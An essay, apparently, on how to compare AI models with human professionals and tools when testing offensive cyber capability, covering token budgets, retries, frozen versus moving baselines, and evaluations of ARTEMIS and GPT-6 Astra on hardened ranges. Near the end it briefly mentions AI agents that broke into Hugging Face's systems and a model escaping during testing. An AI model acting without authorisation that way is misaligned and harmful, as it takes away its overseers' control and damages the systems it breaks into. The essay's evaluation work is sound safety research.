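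One missed flaw doesn't establish what a system can't do. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes how AFuzz, an AI agent for finding flaws, started from a flaw that another agent, Big Sleep, had discovered in Chrome's JavaScript engine and found a related one that Big Sleep had not. In a test on only the second flaw, AFuzz would have scored 100% and Big Sleep zero.

A fairer set would include flaws that fuzzers found, flaws that people found and planted flaws that nobody has searched for. The evaluator can then report results for each group separately. Planted flaws are useful because the evaluator knows how many there are, although whoever plants them may make them unusually easy or hard to find.

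### Is a scanner too low a bar?

Security professionals routinely outperform scanners, which is partly why companies still pay for penetration tests. GPT-4 nominally beat two well-known tools in 2024, but that did not make it capable of carrying out a major attack by itself. If beating a scanner were enough to require the strictest safeguards, developers would have had to apply them to models that could barely find a flaw without a description of it, and people would soon stop taking the threshold seriously.

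This objection is right about severe attacks on hardened targets. A bank's defenders have already run the scanners and fixed the flaws they found, so a model that does slightly better than a scanner is still far from being able to break in.

It is much less convincing for mass attacks, where existing tools determine how much money and effort each success currently takes, and a model can increase the danger without matching a professional. For the FortiGate campaign, a tool baseline would measure how many more devices the attacker compromised with AI than they would have with ordinary password-guessing software, for the same money and effort.

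Tools also sometimes set a higher bar than human professionals. Fuzzers found three quarters of the contest's flaws in C with a few hours of computing for each test setup, and many professionals would struggle to match that. A model could therefore outperform a professional at finding such flaws yet add almost nothing to what an attacker can already do with free software. OpenAI's "net new" requirement would exclude that case.

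If a model with good scaffolding and access to existing tools achieves no more than the tools alone and is no cheaper, there is little reason to expect the model to make mass attacks worse.

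## Equal conditions and a fixed date

After choosing a comparator, an evaluator still has to decide what resources each side gets. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools. This is easy for an exam question but harder for an attack on a network, because a person needs sleep and a screen, while an AI system needs a scaffold and a token budget (the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt).

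The table lists eight conditions on which the two sides may differ.

| Condition | Common mismatch | Side it usually favours | What to look for in a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A limit of an hour or two | The AI system, which works faster | The hours each side had |
| Money | A small token budget | The professionals | The token limit, and whether scores were still rising when it took effect |
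| Attempts | Ten runs for the AI system, one for each person | The AI system | Phrases such as "best of ten" or "at least one success" |
| Tools | A text-only connection to graphical software | The professionals | The software each side could use, including AI assistants |
| Starting access | Only one side begins inside the network | The side that begins inside | The point where the attack starts |
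| Information | Hints, source code or confirmation of a right answer | The side that gets them | The full instructions to each side |
| Active defenders | Nobody responds to alarms | The noisier side, often the AI system | Whether anyone could interrupt the attack |
| Penalties for detection | Alarms cost nothing | The side that tries more things, often the AI system | Points or attempts lost for each alarm |

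In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). A red team on an ordinary job has to get in first and usually tries to avoid attention. Comparing a model's result on the range with a red team's record on ordinary jobs would therefore favour the model on three of the eight conditions.

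Putting the red team on the same range fixes this only if the team knows the rules. Professionals who assume someone is watching will work slowly and avoid noisy methods, which wastes their time if nobody is. The evaluator should tell both the team and the AI whether there are defenders and what the penalty is for setting off an alarm.

### How much the AI system may spend

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured time horizons on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, new models would take about ten months to raise the horizon as much as the larger budget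 did.

Part of an increase like this can come from extra attempts. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and solves 50. If evaluators rerun only the 50 failures with more tokens, the model will solve about 25 of them, raising its score to about 75, even if the extra tokens make no difference.

A better method is to run every task with the large budget and record how many tokens the model used before it succeeded. The evaluator can then calculate what the score would have been with any smaller budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this sort of comparison, in which the model, the task and the completed run stay the same and only the limit changes.

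AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found an even larger effect than Lyptus. It estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's collection takes 12 hours. Still, if a developer set its threshold at an eight-hour horizon, the same model could be well below it with the small budget and well above it with the large one.

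The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months with the small budget, they would double about every three months with the large one.

These effects are large because long tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A fixed token limit therefore allows a full attempt at short tasks but stops the model partway through long ones. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour corporate attack, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

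How much extra tokens help depends on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with token budgets far above the usual ones in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. On a medical benchmark, raising it from 16,000 to ten million added only 0.3 points. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores probably understate what the models can do.

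The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. Defensive work may offer fewer such checks. On BOTS v1, a defensive security test, *Beyond Success Rate* found no meaningful improvement from extra spending. If that holds more widely, tests with small budgets will underestimate offensive capability more than defensive capability.

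A flat result doesn't always mean that a model has reached its limit. In the same paper, DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but the researchers had capped the budget at a low level before the run, so it could not grow much. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, a reader should check that its score stopped rising before the evaluators stopped the test.

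AISI and Irregular discuss how to choose a token limit in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026). In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The paper's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for 25 times the tokens. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens.

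Cost per success is a useful guide to when to stop increasing the token budget. It is very high when the budget is tiny, because the model almost never finishes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. An attacker who cares about cost would stop near the lowest point, but an evaluator should test larger budgets, because an attacker with one valuable target may accept a high cost.

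Large token budgets are affordable for most tests of this kind, so a developer saves very little money by testing its model with only two million tokens. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,600, roughly the same as 60 hours of a professional's time at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used.

### When more time reverses the ranking

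In 2024, METR's RE-Bench compared AI agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine learning research tasks. When each side had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours, split across several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The agents wrote and tested code much faster, which gave them a large advantage in a short test. The experts needed time to understand each problem, but they kept improving their solutions for longer. A developer could have announced that AI had overtaken researchers if it published only the two-hour result, or that AI was far behind if it published only the 32-hour result.

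Those models are long obsolete, and a time limit that once favoured people may no longer do so. In Jaffe and Sherburn's 2026 comparison, Opus 5.5 reached the best expert's level sooner and was still slightly ahead when the computing time ran out. The RE-Bench results are still a good reason to report scores at several time limits, since scores at a single limit can't show whether one side is about to overtake the other.

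Current models can also make good use of long periods. When *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two, the model succeeded on 47 of the 49 tasks in the benchmark's first tier, up from 42. The paper attributes the improvement to having time to build and run attacks, rather than to new ability in cryptanalysis. That distinction matters for studying how models reason, but much less for setting a capability threshold, because an attacker can also wait sixteen hours.

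### Equal time, equal cost or usual working conditions

An evaluator can give the AI system and the professional the same time, the same money or whatever each would normally have. In an invented example where the AI system costs $20 an hour and the professional $60, this choice determines which one wins.

| Rule | AI system solves | Professional solves | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour each | 8 | 3 | AI system |
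| Eight hours each | 11 | 12 | Professional |
| $480 each | 13, in 24 hours | 12, in eight hours | AI system |

Equal time is the right rule when something beyond the attacker's control, such as a patch or a response by defenders, ends the attack. Real intruders often have much longer than a ten-hour contest allows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's finding that intruders in 2025 had been in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them.

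The evaluator should measure this time in calendar days. In 14 days, an AI system can work for 336 hours, while a professional who works ten eight-hour days has only 80. Limiting the AI system to 80 hours would remove one of its advantages. A human team working in shifts could match the AI system's hours. The 14 days also reflect how carefully today's intruders behave, so defenders might catch a less careful AI system much sooner.

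Equal cost is the right rule when an attacker or employer could choose between paying people and running a model. It suits mass attacks and thresholds that mention cost, such as Google DeepMind's threshold on replacing research teams. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $60 an hour would cost $1,200, enough for about 14 such runs. An evaluator who allows the model only one run gives the human side about 14 times as much money.

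Cost is a poor basis for comparing a model with people when the people are hard to hire for reasons other than money. A criminal may be unable to hire a skilled attacker at any reasonable price, because few skilled people will take the job. The relevant comparison is then between the model and whoever the criminal could recruit.

Each side should work under its usual conditions when the developer wants to know whether an AI system could replace a particular group in practice. A red team would get the weeks, tools and colleagues it normally has, and the AI system would get a good scaffold and a large budget. The result would show whether the AI system can do the job, but not which side is more efficient. This rule is easy to abuse because the evaluator decides what is usual, so the evaluator should write down the conditions for both sides before seeing any results.

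A report should give the number of tokens each system used as well as the limit, because the limit doesn't show actual use. In some *AppSci-Bench* tests, Claude Code used two to three times as many tokens as the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Code wasn't subject to the scaffold's limits, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because the scaffold never reached its token limit.

### One success in ten attempts

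*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success as an advantage for attackers, and the need for attackers to get through every defence as an advantage for defenders. Which advantage matters more depends partly on what happens after a failed attempt.

If failed attempts have no consequences, an AI system with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt is almost as dangerous as one that succeeds every time. In 22 attempts, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At $85 a run, those attempts would cost less than $1,900.

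If failure can alert a defender, the attacker may not get another attempt. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that a failed attempt leads defenders to shut the attacker out for good. An attempt ends the contest with a success with probability *p*, or with a lockout with probability (1 − *p*) × *d*. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of eventual success is therefore:

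*p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)*

The table compares an AI system that succeeds in 10% of attempts with a professional who succeeds in 40%, assuming defenders react to both the same way.

| Chance that a failure leads to a lockout | AI system eventually succeeds | Professional eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% | 93% |
| 50% | 18% | 57% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% |

Without defenders, the AI system and the professional are equally sure to get in eventually. When half of failed attempts lead to a lockout, the professional is about three times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who uses an undefended range and allows many attempts, counting a single success as a pass, could therefore conclude that the AI system matches the professional, even though it would be far behind on a well-defended network.

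A report should state separately which tasks a model can solve and how reliably it solves them. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs, which excludes most lucky successes. They then measure how often the model succeeds on those tasks. Reach matters more for an attacker who can fail without consequences, while reliability matters more for one who may get only one chance.

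*AppSci-Bench* has a model build each AI agent three times and bases its main score on the lowest result for each test item, rather than the highest. This makes sense for a business that will install one agent and depend on it. In a test of cyberattacks, the same rule would hide most of the danger, because a model that broke into a network in two of three runs would score zero.

A new run also gives the AI system a fresh copy of the network, which undoes any damage from the previous run, such as a crashed server or a locked account. A professional in one long session has to work around such mistakes. If the AI system gets fresh copies, the professional should be able to ask for them too.

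Learning whether an answer is right is another hidden advantage. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9 points when they did not. Participants in capture-the-flag contests also learn whether a flag is right, so the comparison can be fair if both sides get the same number of guesses. However, a thief in a company's network gets no such confirmation of which files are valuable.

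### Checking a report's human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* concerns chemical and biological evaluations, but its requirements for human baselines apply equally well to cyberattacks and AI research. A reader can use them, together with AISI's advice on reporting an AI system's limits, to check a comparison:

- How many people took part, what were their qualifications, and how did the evaluators recruit them?
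- What resources did they have, including time and AI assistance?
- How did their test differ from the AI system's?
- Did the evaluators use the same kind of score for both sides, and how uncertain is it?
- What limits on tokens, steps, cost or time did the AI system have?
- If nobody tested people, why not, and how did the evaluators arrive at the figure they used instead?

Uncertainty is a particular problem when the report uses the best human result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* points out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify, and proposes reporting the percentage of people the AI system outperforms.

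Developers often leave some of these questions unanswered. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none. Companies could fix much of this with little effort by copying one another's best practices.

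Even careful evaluators can revise their estimates of how long a task takes a human. In an early account of its corporate range, AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the 32-step attack. It later raised the estimate to roughly 20 hours. A model that completed the attack would appear to have done about 43% more expert work under the later estimate. Readers who compare two reports on the same range should therefore check that both use the same human estimate.

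STREAM's questions leave out one that matters more each year, which is when the evaluators measured the baseline.

### Freezing the baseline

A baseline can quickly become outdated. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the harder capture-the-flag challenges in its study were very difficult for both novices and technical users, even with eight hours and chatbots running the best models of August 2025. RAND later found that people without cyber expertise could solve all of them using AI agents. Participants had AI in both cases, so "with AI assistance" is an incomplete description of a baseline unless the report also gives the model, the tools and the date.

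A developer can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, as OpenAI does for some of its thresholds. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a novice who uses the model with one who has "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. Both of its self-improvement thresholds refer to 2024.

The cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework don't specify a year, so it's unclear which standards a "hardened" target has to meet. A target that was hardened by the standards of 2021 may be easy to break into now. The "net new" criterion mentions 2021, but only as an example of when the existing tools might date from, so OpenAI could choose a later year without changing the wording. It could also change the wording in the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

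Changing the baseline year could greatly affect the result. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 30% with 2026 tools and 35% with a new model. The model adds 25 percentage points to the older baseline but only 5 to the newer one. A developer could make the same model look nearly harmless instead of clearly dangerous by changing the baseline year in its policy.

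The main difficulty with a frozen baseline is measuring it later. This is easy for software, because an evaluator can keep an old scanner and run it again, but harder for people. An evaluator in 2026 could ask researchers to work without AI, but their results wouldn't show what they could have done in 2024. Those who have used AI every day for two years may be out of practice at working alone, and they will also know about discoveries made since then.

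The best solution is to measure people before the result is needed to assess a threshold, and to keep the tasks and a record of the conditions and each attempt. OpenAI can compare its current researchers with those of 2024 only to the extent that it kept good records in 2024.

A fixed baseline can also stop reflecting the danger a model poses. Defenders patch systems and buy better tools, so a model that could have caused a disaster in 2021 might achieve little against 2026 networks. If the baseline never changes, eventually every new model will exceed it, even those much weaker than models anyone can download.

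### Professionals who use AI

A moving baseline compares a model with what people and tools can do at the time of the test. Since professionals now use AI, this often means comparing the model with people who have access to AI.

*AppSci-Bench* let the people in its human baseline use Claude Code with Opus 4.8, the same model used by the AI system they were compared with. Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored 0.58 out of 1 and the AI system 0.54. The people's average was higher on four tasks and the AI system's on three. The AI system's figures exclude failed builds, which favours it, and it had a three-hour limit, while the people had a soft limit of four hours.

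This comparison suggests that a person adds a little to Opus 4.8. People were better at finding out what the simulated client wanted. They uncovered 83% of the requirements that the client revealed only when asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. With two people per task, the test is too small to measure the difference precisely.

A professional who uses AI is a sensible comparator if a company wants to know whether it still needs the professional, but a bad one for deciding whether a model has become dangerous. If the professional can use the model under test, they can submit its work unchanged, so they will do at least as well as the model unless they make its work worse. A model might never meet a threshold that requires it to clearly outperform such a person, however capable it becomes.

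### The open-weight lag

The same problem can arise when the baseline is publicly available technology, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon's cyber threshold, for example, gives no date for the public research and tools in its baseline, so the baseline could include each new open-weight model as it comes out.

AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months.

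The lag can prevent a model from ever reaching a threshold. If open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones, the closed models' advantage is:

*advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)*

Suppose time horizons double every five months and open-weight models are five months behind closed ones. The best closed model's horizon will then always be twice that of the best open-weight model. Suppose also that a developer has promised stronger safeguards once its model's horizon is four times the baseline.

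| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Closed model relative to the moving baseline | Closed model relative to the month 0 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 times | 2 times |
| 5 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2 times | 8 times |
| 20 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 2 times | 32 times |

The developer must add the safeguards in month 5 under the frozen baseline but never under the moving one, even though its model's horizon grows from two hours to 32. A shorter lag makes the threshold harder to reach. If open-weight models had been ten months behind, the developer's model would have had a fourfold advantage and reached the threshold. If the lag had then shrunk to five months, the model would have dropped back below the threshold despite having become more capable.

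Closed models can have the same effect if the baseline includes them. Suppose each new model is 30% better than the best one already on sale, and the threshold is a 50% improvement. No single release reaches it, but after ten releases the best model is almost 14 times as capable as the one used for the first baseline.

In practice, the lag varies. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that another leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the best closed American models on cyber ability. A moving baseline could still produce a warning if closed models suddenly pulled ahead, but it would miss steady progress shared by open-weight and closed models.

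### The case for a moving baseline

Safeguards prevent less misuse when attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. If a free model can already carry out an attack, restricting an equally capable hosted model mainly inconveniences its legitimate users, including defenders. Hugging Face's responders, for example, had to use an open-weight model when commercial models refused to analyse the July attack. A developer that compared its models only with the tools of 2021 could not account for what attackers can now get elsewhere.

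AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker who needs only that level of ability already has a much cheaper option than the closed model.

But this argument applies only to misuse. A model that escapes during testing is just as dangerous when people can already download a similar one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems would have done the same damage whatever free models existed at the time. For a model acting without authorisation, the baseline should change when defences improve, not when competitors release new models.

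The argument is also weaker for the most capable models. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, safeguards on a new closed model give defenders that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same abilities freely. Defenders would lose that time if the developer skipped the safeguards because open-weight models would soon catch up.

A sensible compromise is to use a frozen baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and a moving one to choose the response. If the model reached the threshold, the developer would have to acknowledge that it is dangerous by the original standard. The developer could still argue that a particular restriction would achieve little because the ability is already widespread, and outsiders could judge that argument separately.

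Even a frozen baseline will eventually need replacing, if only because models will solve all of its tasks. The developer should then test at least one model against both the old and the new baseline. If the model exceeds the old one by 40 points and the new one by 5, readers will know that a later report of "only 5 points above baseline" is due to the new baseline, not a safer model.

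## One system judged against each baseline

ARTEMIS, the scaffold that came second in the 2025 contest on a university network, is easy to judge against several baselines because ten professionals attempted the same task. GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical for cybersecurity, is far more capable, but its main test results don't include human scores, so it is harder to compare with those baselines.

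### ARTEMIS rescored

The median score of the ten professionals was 59.0, halfway between the fifth best (65.0) and the sixth (53.0). A2, the stronger version of ARTEMIS, scored 95.2, which is 61% higher. A1, the cheaper version, scored 53.2. As Lin and colleagues say, A1 outperformed half of the participants, but it scored below the median because it beat the sixth professional by only 0.2 points. A1 would therefore meet a threshold of "better than half of professionals" but not one of "better than the median professional".

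The best professional, P1, scored 111.4, so A2 fell 15% short of that baseline.

Pooling the professionals' findings makes the gap much larger. Together they submitted 69 valid findings covering 49 different flaws, while A2 found nine. Lin and colleagues don't give a pooled score, but it would be at least P1's 111.4, since the pool includes everything P1 found. A2's score is lower than that.

The pooled figure is high partly because it combines ten people's searches. Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people, so each extra person added a lot to the total. Together, the ten professionals worked for about 100 hours, which would cost $6,000 at $60 an hour. The same money would pay for about ten runs of A2, which would have to add about five new flaws each to match the pool. Lin and colleagues ran A2 only once, so we can't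 tell from their data whether repeated runs would add that many.

The costs in the table are based on the assumptions that professionals cost $60 an hour for ten hours and that each version of ARTEMIS spent money evenly over its run.

| Measure | Median professional | Best professional | A2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 59.0 | 111.4 | 95.2 | 53.2 |
| Valid findings | 6.5 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Cost per hour | $60 | $60 | $59 | $18 |
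| Cost per point | $10.20 | $5.40 | $6.20 | $3.40 |

A2 costs almost the same per hour as a professional. Per point, it is cheaper than the median professional but more expensive than P1. A1 is cheaper than both, although it finished seventh with a score below the median. Under a threshold based on cost, A1 could be the more worrying version.

These verdicts depend on the $60 figure. At the roughly $200 an hour that the researchers paid the professionals, A2 is about 70% cheaper per hour, and its cost per point is about a third of P1's.

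#### The missing scanner result

Lin and colleagues report no separate scanner run, so ARTEMIS has no measured tool baseline. But their difficulty ratings allow a rough estimate of one. For detection, a rating of 1 means the weakness is part of a system's documented functions, 2 means a scanner can detect it, and 3 means finding it takes a trivial manual check. Higher ratings mean finding it takes specialised tools or more work.

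Five of A2's nine valid findings are rated 1 or 2, so a scanner might have detected them. A scanner probably could not have detected the other four. Some scanners also try default passwords, which Lin and colleagues rate 3, so the table also gives a stricter count.

| Valid findings | Median professional | Best professional | A2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Rated above 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

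On the stricter count, A1 and six of the ten professionals found nothing that a good scanner would have missed. All four valid findings from CyAgent with GPT-5, another agent in the contest, were rated exactly 2. An evaluator could have mistaken these findings for evidence of a new ability, when a scanner might have produced them all.

A scanner might have found more flaws than A2, which found nine in total. One professional, P4, submitted ten flaws with a rating of 2, so a scanner that detected every flaw with that rating would have found at least ten. But it would not have exploited them, and someone would have had to separate them from the false alarms.

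The university already required monthly scans with Qualys, a commercial scanner. Either Qualys missed the flaws a scanner could be expected to find, or staff had not yet fixed what it reported. The scan reports from the month of the contest would show which, and would provide the missing baseline with almost no extra work.

### OpenAI's evidence about Astra

A model can reach the Critical level through zero-day exploits or a whole attack on a hardened target. The evidence OpenAI published when it designated Astra in September 2026 is mainly about exploits.

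Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Their details became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Memorised answers may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. During the test, Astra found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about.

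Security experts also led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control.

OpenAI gives no human result for any of these tests. Its announcement compares the new model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which was less capable and used more tokens. This shows progress, but a model can be much better than its predecessor and still be worse than a professional.

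The browser result implicitly compares Astra with human experts, because skilled people constantly search popular browsers for flaws and Astra found some they had missed. But people also regularly find new browser flaws, so the result suggests that Astra can do specialists' work, not that it does it better. It also doesn't show how long a specialist would have needed to find the same flaws.

The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems without human intervention, but OpenAI describes only a few and doesn't explain how much the experts did while Astra worked. The published evidence therefore better supports Astra's ability to break into difficult targets than its ability to break into many of them by itself.

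### FrontierCyber: difficulty without a human comparator

Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
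| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Each challenge has a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, but Irregular doesn't plant a flaw or choose an attack route. It therefore can't know in advance how hard the challenge is. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the company predicts difficulty from the target, the goal and the starting conditions. The prediction depends on how readable the code is, how thoroughly people have already searched it for flaws, how often they have found any, what access the model starts with, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are.

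For a phone or other device, Irregular starts with the most similar software it can rate, then adjusts that rating for the entry point, the goal and the device's settings. After the test, the company examines what the model did and compares the predictions with the results. This process doesn't require a person to attempt the challenge.

This makes it possible to rate hundreds of challenges cheaply, but the ratings don't correspond to levels of human skill. A "Hard" challenge might take a good professional two days or two months. The ratings may not rank difficulty correctly for models either. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the predicted difficulty rose from Easy to Hard, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong, but random errors should mostly cancel out within a large group, so either the groups are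 small or the predictions miss something that affects how well models do.

How much we can infer from the lack of Elite successes depends on the number of attempts. If there were 20 Elite challenges, for example, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14% on similar challenges.

Irregular could connect its ratings to human ability by paying professionals to attempt about ten challenges from each group. If the professionals usually solved the Medium challenges in a week and never solved the Elite ones, it would be much easier to relate a model's results to a capability threshold.

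#### Why the ratings apply to one dated version

The challenges use real systems, so their difficulty changes. A patch can remove the easiest way in. Someone may also publish a flaw that the model would previously have had to discover, so a challenge that tested discovery in June may test the use of published information in September.

Irregular records the exact challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules as a dated snapshot. Results from different months still aren't comparable, because people can still publish flaws in the software after it is frozen. So Irregular compares models only when it runs them on the same snapshot at the same time.

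A developer therefore can't reuse Astra's 86 solutions as the baseline for a model released in 2027. It would have to rerun Astra alongside the new model and have professionals attempt the snapshot in the same period.

#### Two meanings of "hardened"

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI concluded that Astra met a threshold that refers to hardened targets. Both conclusions can be right, because Irregular and OpenAI tested Astra against different systems and neither specifies which attackers a hardened system has to resist.

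One of Astra's successes on FrontierCyber was in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a malicious page can do. In OpenAI's test, Astra also got past the sandbox. Counting both as "broke into a browser" would treat two very different achievements as the same.

Irregular's other tests suggest that Astra improved least at avoiding detection, which would matter a great deal on a network with a security team. It scored 52% on those tests, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

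### Zero Energy

After Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in April 2026, AISI said it could not be sure the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI has since built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest.

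Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a way in. The model starts with a network connection but no password, and must obtain a credential that would give it control of the Windows systems in the research section.

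Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the time and cost from the technical report, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

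An infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

With 11 successes in 11 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 76% at 95% confidence. This lower bound applies only to Zero Energy, not to hardened networks in general.

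#### Conditions that favoured the models

A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no passwords. Mathur reports that AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result shows what the models can do once they have access to a network, but not whether they could have gained that access. AISI plans to fix the problem and test both starting positions in the next version.

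The range also had no security staff or AI to respond to incidents. AISI had turned off Windows features that protect stored credentials because they didn't work well in the simulation. The software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do.

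AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This reasonably describes the models' ability on the range, since a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve their results. But it would be wrong to treat the result as a floor for attacks on real companies, because a real attacker would have to break in first and might face defenders who respond.

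#### What the result can be compared with

Press accounts of the technical report mention no human attempt on Zero Energy. The closest thing to one is the NCSC's review, which found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI. But reviewing a design is much easier to get wrong than attacking the finished network, and AISI's own review missed the router error. So the reviewers' failure to find a route is only weak evidence that professional attackers would also have failed.

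The result does support a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which faced the same range and never succeeded. It also supports a partial comparison with professionals on cost. At $60 an hour, $429 would pay for about seven hours of a professional's time, and $168 for less than three, so GPT-6 Astra was cheaper unless a professional could complete Zero Energy within a working day. It seems unlikely that many could, given how long the range took the model and how much work went into securing it.

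The result can't show whether Astra is better than a professional, because a professional might take two weeks and still succeed every time, or whether a team would have been faster. AISI could answer both questions by having a few professionals and one red team attempt the same version of the range, including the router error, so that everyone starts from the same position.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, Help Net Security reports. He also warns that the test doesn't prove they could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation.

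### The verdicts

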